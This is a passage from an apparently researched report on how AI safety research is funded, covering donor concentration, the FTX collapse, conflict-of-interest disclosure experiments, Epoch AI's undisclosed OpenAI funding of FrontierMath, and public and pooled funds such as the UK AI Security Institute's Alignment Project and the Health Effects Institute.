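Such limits protect a group because if it loses its largest donor, it still has at least half its budget. They also give smaller donors more power than the size of their donations suggests. Suppose an institute gets $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others. If the others leave, the institute must either return nearly all of the Good Ventures money or abandon its limit, probably when it is in a weak position to negotiate with its one remaining donor.

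Coefficient advises new donors, so it has an interest in the call for more funders. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes and more than doubled the amount from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Coefficient to find and examine grants, according to Tuna's interview in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. If ten new donors all took Coefficient's advice, its grantees would be less vulnerable to any one of them leaving, but a researcher whose proposal Coefficient's staff had rejected would benefit much less.

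More donors will therefore make research more independent only if different people choose the grants, and wealthy donors have good reasons to use the same grantmakers. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, says that Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes, and to avoid hiring a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of these on their own, so it makes sense to give the money to an organization such as Coefficient. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected new donors to defer to existing organizations like his for well under half of the AI money, partly because roughly half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

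### Would new funders think differently?

New grantmakers need experienced staff, and the quickest way to get them is to hire from existing grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on diseases. Berger told Smith that the two organizations choose many of the same areas and compare notes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns of groupthink because many of the groups that monitor Anthropic already share a worldview with its staff.

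Green made the same complaint about RAND's sponsors, that several funders with one outlook check each other very little. The objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to every current funder. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, certification of data centers and off-switches, and it is hard to imagine a foundation with large holdings of OpenAI shares taking the lead on those. In the forecast, however, his fund's share falls from 6 to 2 percent. The funders that most clearly disagree with the labs are growing more slowly than the funders with ties to them.

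More funders also make it easier for a harmful project to find money. If each can act alone, the project needs only one funder who misjudges it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, assuming they judge independently.

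The same arithmetic is the reason for wanting more funders. If most donors find a sound study unwelcome, so that each has only a 30 percent chance of supporting it, having five independent funders raises its chance of funding from 30 to 83 percent. If the funders agreed to pay only for projects that at least two of them had approved, the dangerous project's chance would fall to 8 percent, slightly lower than with a single funder, while the unwelcome study would still have a 47 percent chance. These numbers assume that the funders judge independently. If the five share staff and opinions, they behave more like one, and most of the extra danger and extra freedom disappears.

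An agreement of that kind makes most sense for projects that could do direct harm, such as experiments that make a model better at designing pathogens. Applied to ordinary research, it would give every skeptical funder a partial veto. A report that criticizes a lab's safety tests seldom poses a risk of direct harm, but a donor with shares in the lab might sincerely come to believe that it does.

Having more funders also creates more administrative work. Each funder wants its own application and reports, and two may accidentally pay for the same work if they don't talk to each other. Prasad and Schneider made a similar complaint about RAND's many clients. Small staffs are a related problem. Manifund lists two people working on AI safety grants at the OpenAI Foundation, or about $125 million per person in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on outside recommenders. One of them, thezvi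 (2025), warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications, even though he worked far longer than the process required, and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

A hurried grantmaker may well treat an existing Coefficient grant as a sign of quality. If so, its money goes to researchers Coefficient has already chosen, and those Coefficient rejected are no better off. Having different kinds of grantmaker can offset this a little. In 2025 Coefficient's average AI safety grant was about $1.8 million and Manifund's was about $26,000. A new researcher with an odd idea needs a small grant, which a large funder has little reason to spend time on.

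### Two shocks

The field has already lost one big funder. In 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, became a major source of AI safety money within a few months. FTX collapsed that November, and nonprofits that had been counting on promised grants never received them. Some also faced demands to return money they already had, because the exchange owed it to its customers.

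The Center for AI Safety had received about $6.5 million from FTX, and the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million, which it said it would return. Both organizations survived FTX's collapse. Coefficient made grants to both around that time and invited other grantees affected by the collapse to apply for help. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team later became METR, one of the best-known independent testers of AI models.

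These groups survived because another large funder already knew their work and had money that didn't depend on FTX, which supports the case for having several funders. But the rescue also left the field more dependent on that funder than before. The surviving groups are also much easier to identify than the projects that never started because a promised grant disappeared.

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including wild animal welfare and research on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, although it had not lost money. It also stopped funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where many ideas about AI safety first appear. Lightcone survived with help from Tallinn's fund and a public appeal to its readers. Few research institutes have thousands of devoted readers, some of whom earn a great deal in the technology industry,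 so most could not rely on a similar appeal.

Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, has since started a fund, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, so Moskovitz's break with him was evidently not permanent. Wild Animal Initiative, which works in one of the areas that Good Ventures left, was still operating in November 2026. Its executive director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told the Associated Press, in the article on KSL, that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Effective altruism, a movement influential among AI safety donors, uses evidence and calculation to try to work out where money does the most good.

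In both cases, the groups that survived found a second funder that did not share the first one's problem. Coefficient had not kept its money at FTX, and Tallinn did not share Good Ventures' reasons for leaving. AI company shares would be a weaker backup, because a crash could hit the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's donors and any fund they had joined in the same month. A crash would probably do less damage to grantees than FTX did in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has written about the coming money, told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face clawbacks even if the industry collapsed.

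### Fear of losing a funder

Unlike shocks, self-censorship is mostly invisible. The best-known testimony comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote "Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper on how scholars study threats to humanity's survival. They argued that the field relied too heavily on a narrow, undemocratic view of the future that many of its funders shared. Cremer then wrote online that, while they were working on the paper, some colleagues had urged them not to publish, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. She said senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing leading figures in effective altruism could cost them funding, including from Coefficient.

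Cremer and Kemp did not claim that any funder had punished them, and acknowledged they did not know whether the fears were justified. Some people who replied thought the critical readers had objected to the quality of the arguments and would have welcomed a better critique. Others pointed out that effective altruists often praise their critics and pay for criticism. These replies reasonably defend the funders, but they don't show that the scholars who gave the warnings were unafraid, and fear alone can change research, as Kempner's respondents reported.

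Smaller signs of the same caution appear inside organizations. An adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings where someone asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He runs a fund that would benefit from more diversified giving, so he isn't neutral. The question may also be innocent, since any sensible charity considers what its main donor wants. It becomes a problem for research when the answer determines which studies go ahead.

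Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, makes a more direct accusation. She says Coefficient won't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The rejection doesn't show who is right, because Coefficient may think that public campaigning for a pause is a bad strategy. Its reason matters more for its reputation than for the field. If most large funders sincerely prefer research done alongside the labs, the selection effect will keep groups that want to stop the labs small, even if no funder is trying to help Anthropic.

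Elmore's accusation appeared in Transformer, which disclosed in the article that Coefficient is its primary funder. Its publication there is at least some evidence that Coefficient tolerates criticism. But one article is a small test, and Coefficient had already invited criticism of its large share of the field. A harder test would be a grantee whose research convinced Coefficient's staff that years of their own grants had been a mistake.

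A second funder helps most when researchers are afraid of offending one organization. A researcher who has annoyed Coefficient can apply to Longview or to Tallinn's fund, and knowing this may make the researcher bolder. A second funder helps much less when researchers are afraid of offending a whole community, because the staff of the other funders go to the same conferences and hear the same gossip. For Cremer and Kemp's colleagues, a useful new funder would have been one with no ties to effective altruism. Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, comes closer to that than most, but its share of the 2026 forecast is about 1 percent.

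Researchers who examine the labs should also refuse some of the new money. METR told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large labs. In the hypothetical above, an institute that refused all money from AI company shares would have $1,240 million of the 2026 forecast open to it, and Coefficient would supply 81 percent of that. In 2025, Coefficient supplied 74 percent of the whole field's funding. For an institute with strict rules, new funders could therefore leave Coefficient more dominant than before.

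## Does disclosing conflicts of interest reduce bias?

An institute that can't afford to refuse a sponsor's money can still disclose it. Disclosing a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it, which may be why *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) finds disclosure in virtually every policy on such conflicts.

A declaration of interests could make the people who sign it more careful, lead readers to give their claims less weight, or let others compare sponsored work with independent work across a field. The Cochrane reviewers could make that comparison for drug trials only because papers usually name their funders.

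### Does disclosure make advisers more honest?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that used jars of coins to test how disclosure affects advisers and the people they advise. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the design and results in full. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students each played an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one adviser's written suggestion, and guessed the value.

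Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but the rest earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value. For about half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Advisers also recorded their own best guess, with a separate reward for accuracy, so the experimenters could compare what advisers believed with what they suggested.

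| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the conflicted advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their private guess to $7.10. Estimators who saw the disclosure moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4. Their errors were significantly larger than those of estimators who had no warning. The drop in their earnings and several other results just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with only 21 to 27 people in each role and condition.

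Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, or may have felt free to mislead someone who had been warned.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the estimators. Those who saw the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, two cents below the true average, because people tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice raised their guesses toward the true value. They did worse because their individual guesses missed by more. An undisclosed conflict did estimators no measurable harm.

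Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four houses near the campus, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each adviser worked with the same estimator on all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, compared with about $204,500 from advisers without a conflict. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected payoffs much as it had in the coin experiment.

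A researcher has more to lose from exaggeration than these anonymous advisers did, because other scientists can check a paper's data and remember an author who misled them. In a later coin-jar experiment, described in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI safety has little of that competition when a lab decides which outsiders may test its unreleased models.

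The advisers also could not turn down the conflict, whereas a researcher who would be embarrassed to declare a consulting contract can refuse it. There is some evidence from medicine that exposure changes conduct. After a Massachusetts law made drug companies' payments to doctors public, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) compared doctors near the state's border with doctors on the other side. Prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug they studied. Companies may also have changed their marketing, so doctors' embarrassment may not explain the whole decline. The result may differ from the one in the laboratory because a searchable public record exposes people more than a sentence they write about themselves.

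### Do readers discount enough?

To discount a claim correctly, a reader has to know how much a conflict distorts it and then correct for that, and both steps are hard. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered quiz questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. When asked for the US population, for example, they saw either 422 million or 141 million, while the true figure was 281 million. Some students were told that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high. Others read a vague warning, modeled on financial firms' legal notices, that its source "may have been trying" to sway them. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

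Giving people unbiased advice for comparison seems to help more than warning them about a conflict of interest. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. A reader of an AI lab's safety claims would presumably benefit more from an outsider's test of the same model than from a longer conflict statement.

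Laboratory experiments on disclosure don't all agree. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may soften the harmful effects of disclosure, but argue that it does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has his own earlier finding to defend, but the objection is a good one for AI safety, because most researchers with a conflict probably believe what they write, and readers who look for deliberate lies won't find them.

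Readers who are willing to use a disclosure still have to find it. Since 2014, the US government's Open Payments database has listed drug and device companies' payments to doctors by name. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans before the database opened and again two years later, and found that it had not made people more likely to know whether their own doctor took industry money.

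The database has been much more useful to researchers than to patients. DeJong and colleagues (2016) linked it to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Doctors who had accepted a single meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. The meals may not have caused this, since salespeople may prefer to feed doctors who already like the drug. But nobody could have measured the difference without the disclosures, and knowing its size gives readers some idea of how much to discount for a payment. AI safety has no comparable estimate, so a reader who learns that a lab paid for a study can only guess how much to discount its findings.

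### Undeclared ties in AI research

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) began the field-wide count in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They collected papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots, from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They sorted authors' affiliations with a program that searched for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". Of 58,687 papers, 27.65 percent had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36 percent in 2022. Over the whole period, the share was 35 percent at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, and 18 percent at workshops.

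Bosten and Kleinberg define conflict of interest broadly, counting every such paper, even if a university researcher simply worked with a company's employee. But they count only ties printed under the authors' names, leaving out grants, shareholdings, free computing and consulting fees, so the proportion of papers with any financial tie to industry could be a good deal higher. They didn't test whether the industry papers reached different conclusions. They propose a mandatory statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper, which many journals already require and ACL conferences did not.

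In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article left out. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but the disclaimer did not identify those authors or their companies.

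The ties don't refute the article's argument, and a specialist would already have known about many of them. But a legislator might not, and the disclaimer isn't much more help to one than the vague warning was to Cain's students. Casper and his co-authors also have a position, which is that demands for more evidence can delay regulation that would produce that evidence.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found signs that undeclared funding is common in research on social media. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search of a large publication database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. The gap is only suggestive, because the first figure is a count of people and the second a count of papers. They also found papers whose authors named an industry funder but declared no competing interests.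 They suspect that most of this reflects lax norms more than concealment, because researchers often don't consider their industry ties relevant.

Under one proposal, journals would ask authors, reviewers and editors about conflicts several times during publication, including past funding, collaborations and special access to data. Journals could also audit old papers, retract those whose authors hid a conflict, and remove reviewers who did the same. A database shared among journals would catch honest mistakes.

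Their most useful proposal may be that public funders use disclosures to direct money to fully independent researchers. Holman and Bruner's simulations suggest that this would help against the selection effect, but a real funder could do it only if researchers disclosed who had funded which work.

### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The problems were new and unpublished, so that models could not have learned the answers in training. The best models scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored a little over 25 percent.

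Hours before that presentation, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark and thanked OpenAI in it for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch had not mentioned OpenAI in the first four versions. In the new one, it didn't explain that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and had most of the solutions.

OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained about it in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and the contractor said they had not been told about OpenAI's role. Some might have refused to help an AI lab. The contractor added that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a company like OpenAI.

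Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post and wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published soon afterward, gave a slightly different account, in which Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly and had asked for it before the November announcement, but the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if only OpenAI's name and the terms were secret, but then Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, which was what mattered most to some of them.

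OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train models on the problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Besiroglu pointed to a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25 percent score. Epoch then said it was finishing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

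This kind of holdout set protects a test better than any statement about funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later test on 48 harder problems. OpenAI had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch had held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-back problems (25 percent) and three of those OpenAI had (11 percent). If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. Eight solved problems are too few to settle the matter, and they don't show whether o3's original score was sound. But the check was possible only because Epoch had disclosed exactly which data OpenAI held, rather than just acknowledging its support.

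Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now has a notice that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. The terms have changed less than the disclosure. OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned, and when Epoch explained the contract in 2025, it still needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch was free to test any company's model and publish the result, which is an important protection. But only OpenAI could run the problems as often as it liked while developing new models.

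### What do research bodies and funders disclose now?

Epoch now publishes more about its funding than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000, nearly all with dates and amounts. Coefficient Giving's grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, or 96 percent of the combined value of the listed donations with amounts. Readers can therefore see that Epoch would have trouble passing the survival test.

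The same page names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients and describes the work, but it gives no amounts. In 2026, Epoch's work for OpenAI included an audit of FrontierMath's data. Readers can see that Epoch works for the companies whose models it measures, but they can't tell whether it could afford to lose them as clients. Epoch also says that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks so that it would have more to spend if AI becomes very important, but it doesn't say how much it invests. These investments also give Epoch a financial interest in how fast AI progresses, which it reports on to the public.

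Coefficient Giving has disclosed more personal ties. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In its public description of the grant, it stated that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also its technical advisers. It added that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then Coefficient's director and engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

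The disclosure gave readers a clear warning, and few funders have published anything as frank. But Coefficient had already decided to make the grant by the time readers saw it. If Karnofsky had left the decision to people without such ties, there would have been less conflict of interest to disclose.

### A model statement

A useful statement for an AI safety paper would describe money, shares, access to models, computing and past jobs, with enough detail for a reader to judge how much each one matters. Here is an example with invented facts:

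> This paper tests a model made by Lab A. Lab A paid our institute $400,000 for other work last year, or 8 percent of our income. Our largest donor supplied 60 percent of our income and owns shares in Lab A. The institute, the authors and their partners own no shares in it. Lab A let us use an unreleased version of the model for three weeks and could have ended our access at any time. It also gave us computing worth about $90,000. One author worked at Lab A until two years ago, and another has applied for a job there. We chose the question and the methods. Lab A read a draft and could ask us to remove security details, but it could not stop publication. It asked for one change, which the appendix describes.

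The statement includes percentages because $400,000 would be a trivial sum to one institute and most of the budget at another. It includes the donor's shares because a lab's fortunes can affect an institute that takes no money from the lab. The sentences about access and the draft show what Lab A could have done if it disliked the result, which a list of payments would not show.

Institutes could publish the same facts in a standard, machine-readable form. Someone could then compare papers by researchers who relied on access provided by a lab with papers by those who did not, much as DeJong and colleagues compared doctors who accepted industry meals with doctors who did not. Journals would need to check a sample of the disclosures, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors often leave out ties they consider harmless.

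Even an accurate disclosure covers only the researchers a sponsor supported. To reveal the selection effect, funders and labs would have to publish data on the applicants they rejected as well, such as how many proposals to test a lab's safety claims they received and how many they approved. Totals would not identify applicants, who may not want their rejections made public.

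## Can public or pooled money replace donors and AI labs?

One public fund already publishes figures that show how many proposals it turned down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project received more than 800 proposals and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

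Public money seems to be only a partial remedy for sponsor dependence. A ministry's budget doesn't depend on OpenAI's share price, and a ministry isn't part of the effective altruism movement. But the sums are small next to private giving, governments have their own hopes for AI, and AI companies and private donors help fund some of the public programs.

### How much public money is there?

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million for that financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. A year later the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spread the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year. Part of that pays AISI's own staff to test AI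 models, so outside researchers will receive only some of it.

The Alignment Project had £27 million (about $36 million) for outsiders. Manifund forecasts that Coefficient Giving alone will give away that much every two weeks in 2026. AISI's earlier programs were smaller. AISI made 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets from AI failures, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security.

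The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky research, put a larger sum into a single idea. Its Safeguarded AI program has £59 million to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA gives its program directors wide freedom to choose and drop projects. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, the chair says that redirecting money from projects that don't work out is the essence of good stewardship. DSIT expects ARIA's total budget to rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30.

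The 2022 act that created ARIA also bars ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years, though they can still shrink its budget. That protection lasts twice as long as an American FFRDC's agreement.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, announced $10.9 million in grants for work on safe AI in 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, mostly does its own work and makes few grants. For 2026, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" to expand work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. More recently, NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have asked universities about a planned program called AI Forge. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, expects awards of roughly $750,000 to $3 million.

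The European Union has no close equivalent of the Alignment Project. Its main research program, Horizon Europe, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027, but AI safety researchers compete for it with researchers in every other field. In 2025 the EU's AI Office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. That contract is for specified help, which makes it closer to the satellite report LeMay ordered from RAND than to the open-ended research RAND did for the Air Force.

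### Who chose the projects?

For the Alignment Project, AISI's own researchers did most of the choosing. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives the procedure.

1. The team checked that applicants were eligible, and AISI researchers called Research Sponsors judged short outlines of the projects.
2. The Research Sponsors worked with the shortlisted applicants, typically for three weeks, to improve their proposals.
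3. A separate panel, which excluded the Research Sponsors, assessed the full applications.
4. A selection board made the funding decisions.

The first step cut more than 800 proposals to 101, and the last two cut those to 60, so about 94 percent of the rejections came before the separate panel saw any proposals. Keeping the Research Sponsors off the panel stopped them from arguing for proposals they had helped to write, but it did not help a researcher whose idea they had disliked from the start.

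The project's 16 backers include four companies with a stake in the research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI gave £5.6 million, 21 percent of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that new partners added in February 2026. At the launch, AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government. Private donors also contributed, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

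OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process. That is believable for this round, because the grant went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. Other funds could adopt the same safeguard by adding sponsors' money only after proposals are ranked. But the project's rules were looser than OpenAI's statement suggests. AISI told applicants that some funders might add their own scoring, and that limits on publication would depend on who funded a project. Researchers were expected to clarify any such requirements with the funder before releasing results.

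There were also personal ties. Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter both sit on the project's advisory board. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first grants, and Kolter is a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Neither tie shows that anyone did a favor, and AISI says it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage. A published record of who stepped aside from which decision would let outsiders check.

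AISI describes three of the funded projects in detail. LawZero is designing an AI system with as little agency as possible, economists at Yale and MIT are studying incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford want to make training more predictable. All three look like serious work on hard problems, and LawZero's approach conflicts with the labs' push to build AI agents. But none of them would produce an embarrassing finding about a product that a funder sells. An alignment fund doesn't have to support research that would, but without an example of it, we can learn little from this list about the findings test.

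Having many backers has not made the funding steady. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

The NSF program kept its sponsors further from the choice of projects. NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures as partners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers. If NSF spent all of it in the $10.9 million round, the donors covered 46 percent of what looked like government funding. NSF judged the proposals by its usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, according to its summary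 of one award.

This arrangement weakens the selection effect, since a researcher whom Coefficient's staff had turned down could still impress NSF's reviewers. The donors' influence came earlier, when they helped decide to create a program on this subject. That influence was mild, and it was open because the call for proposals carried both donors' logos.

The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab would depend on companies much more heavily. The Treasury is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that the lab will be an independent nonprofit. Credits cost a company less than their face value and can be spent only on its own models. A lab that builds its methods around those models could find it awkward to report that they help people make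 pathogens.

### What do governments want from AI safety research?

The UK government has been open about its motives for funding safety research. In DSIT's announcement of the OpenAI money, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it. The Treasury likewise argues that the economic benefits depend on protection from new threats. These are respectable reasons to pay for safety research, but a minister who wants people to trust AI has little use for a study that finds AI untrustworthy.

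The state also invests in AI companies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget gave £120 million more to AISI and £140 million more to the state's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. AISI also depends on the labs, because it needs their agreement to examine models before release. Public money therefore comes from an interested party, although this doesn't prove that AISI would avoid funding a hostile study.

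Ministers can quickly redirect a public sponsor when their priorities change. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government wanted it to concentrate on crime and threats to national security, and argued that this would make people confident enough to use AI. The Challenge Fund opened a few weeks later, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the fund's purpose in almost the same terms, as protecting national security and encouraging AI adoption across the economy.

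For someone who studies bias, this clearly failed the questions test, because the subject was dropped when the sponsor's politics changed, regardless of the state of the research. The UK remained interested in severe risks from AI after the name change. The Alignment Project, which is about keeping powerful systems under human control, opened five months later.

The US AI Safety Institute changed more sharply. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions for the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and called for reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that innovators would no longer face such limits.

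Under a plan from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (NIST, 2026). The stated purposes include the global adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". A finding that a Chinese model is insecure would serve those purposes better than the same finding about an American model. The plan would also cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

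The White House had asked for far deeper cuts the year before, when NIST (2025) proposed a 2026 budget of $831.9 million, a reduction of about $628 million. Congress refused and gave the agency $1.85 billion. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely protected research funding that year, and that the next request again proposes cuts to NIST, NSF and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). American researchers have some protection because the president can propose cuts but Congress has to approve them.

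That protection doesn't cover individual grants. In the spring of 2025, NSF cancelled more than a thousand of them, many on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer matched its priorities. Many of the scientists in Kempner's survey censored themselves even though they hadn't lost a grant, and actual cancellations will presumably frighten scientists more.

Governments still make useful sponsors because their interests differ from those of donors and labs. A British ministry may care about growth figures that don't concern a billionaire in California, but it has no reason to care whether a study offends effective altruists. Public money would do most for independence if it were one large source among several and outside scientists chose the projects. If it were the only source, researchers would depend on government instead of on donors and labs.

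### Two pooled funds

A pooled fund combines money from several interested parties under a board that none of them is supposed to control. Pooled funds have one widely admired example and one notorious one.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies the health effects of air pollution. Since 1980, the EPA and the car and engine makers it regulates have each paid about half of HEI's core costs. Neither sponsor has a seat on its board. The sponsors comment on its research plans, but a committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews each finished study, and HEI publishes that critique alongside the researchers' report. HEI publishes every study, regardless of which sponsor the results favor, and takes no position on what the rules should be.

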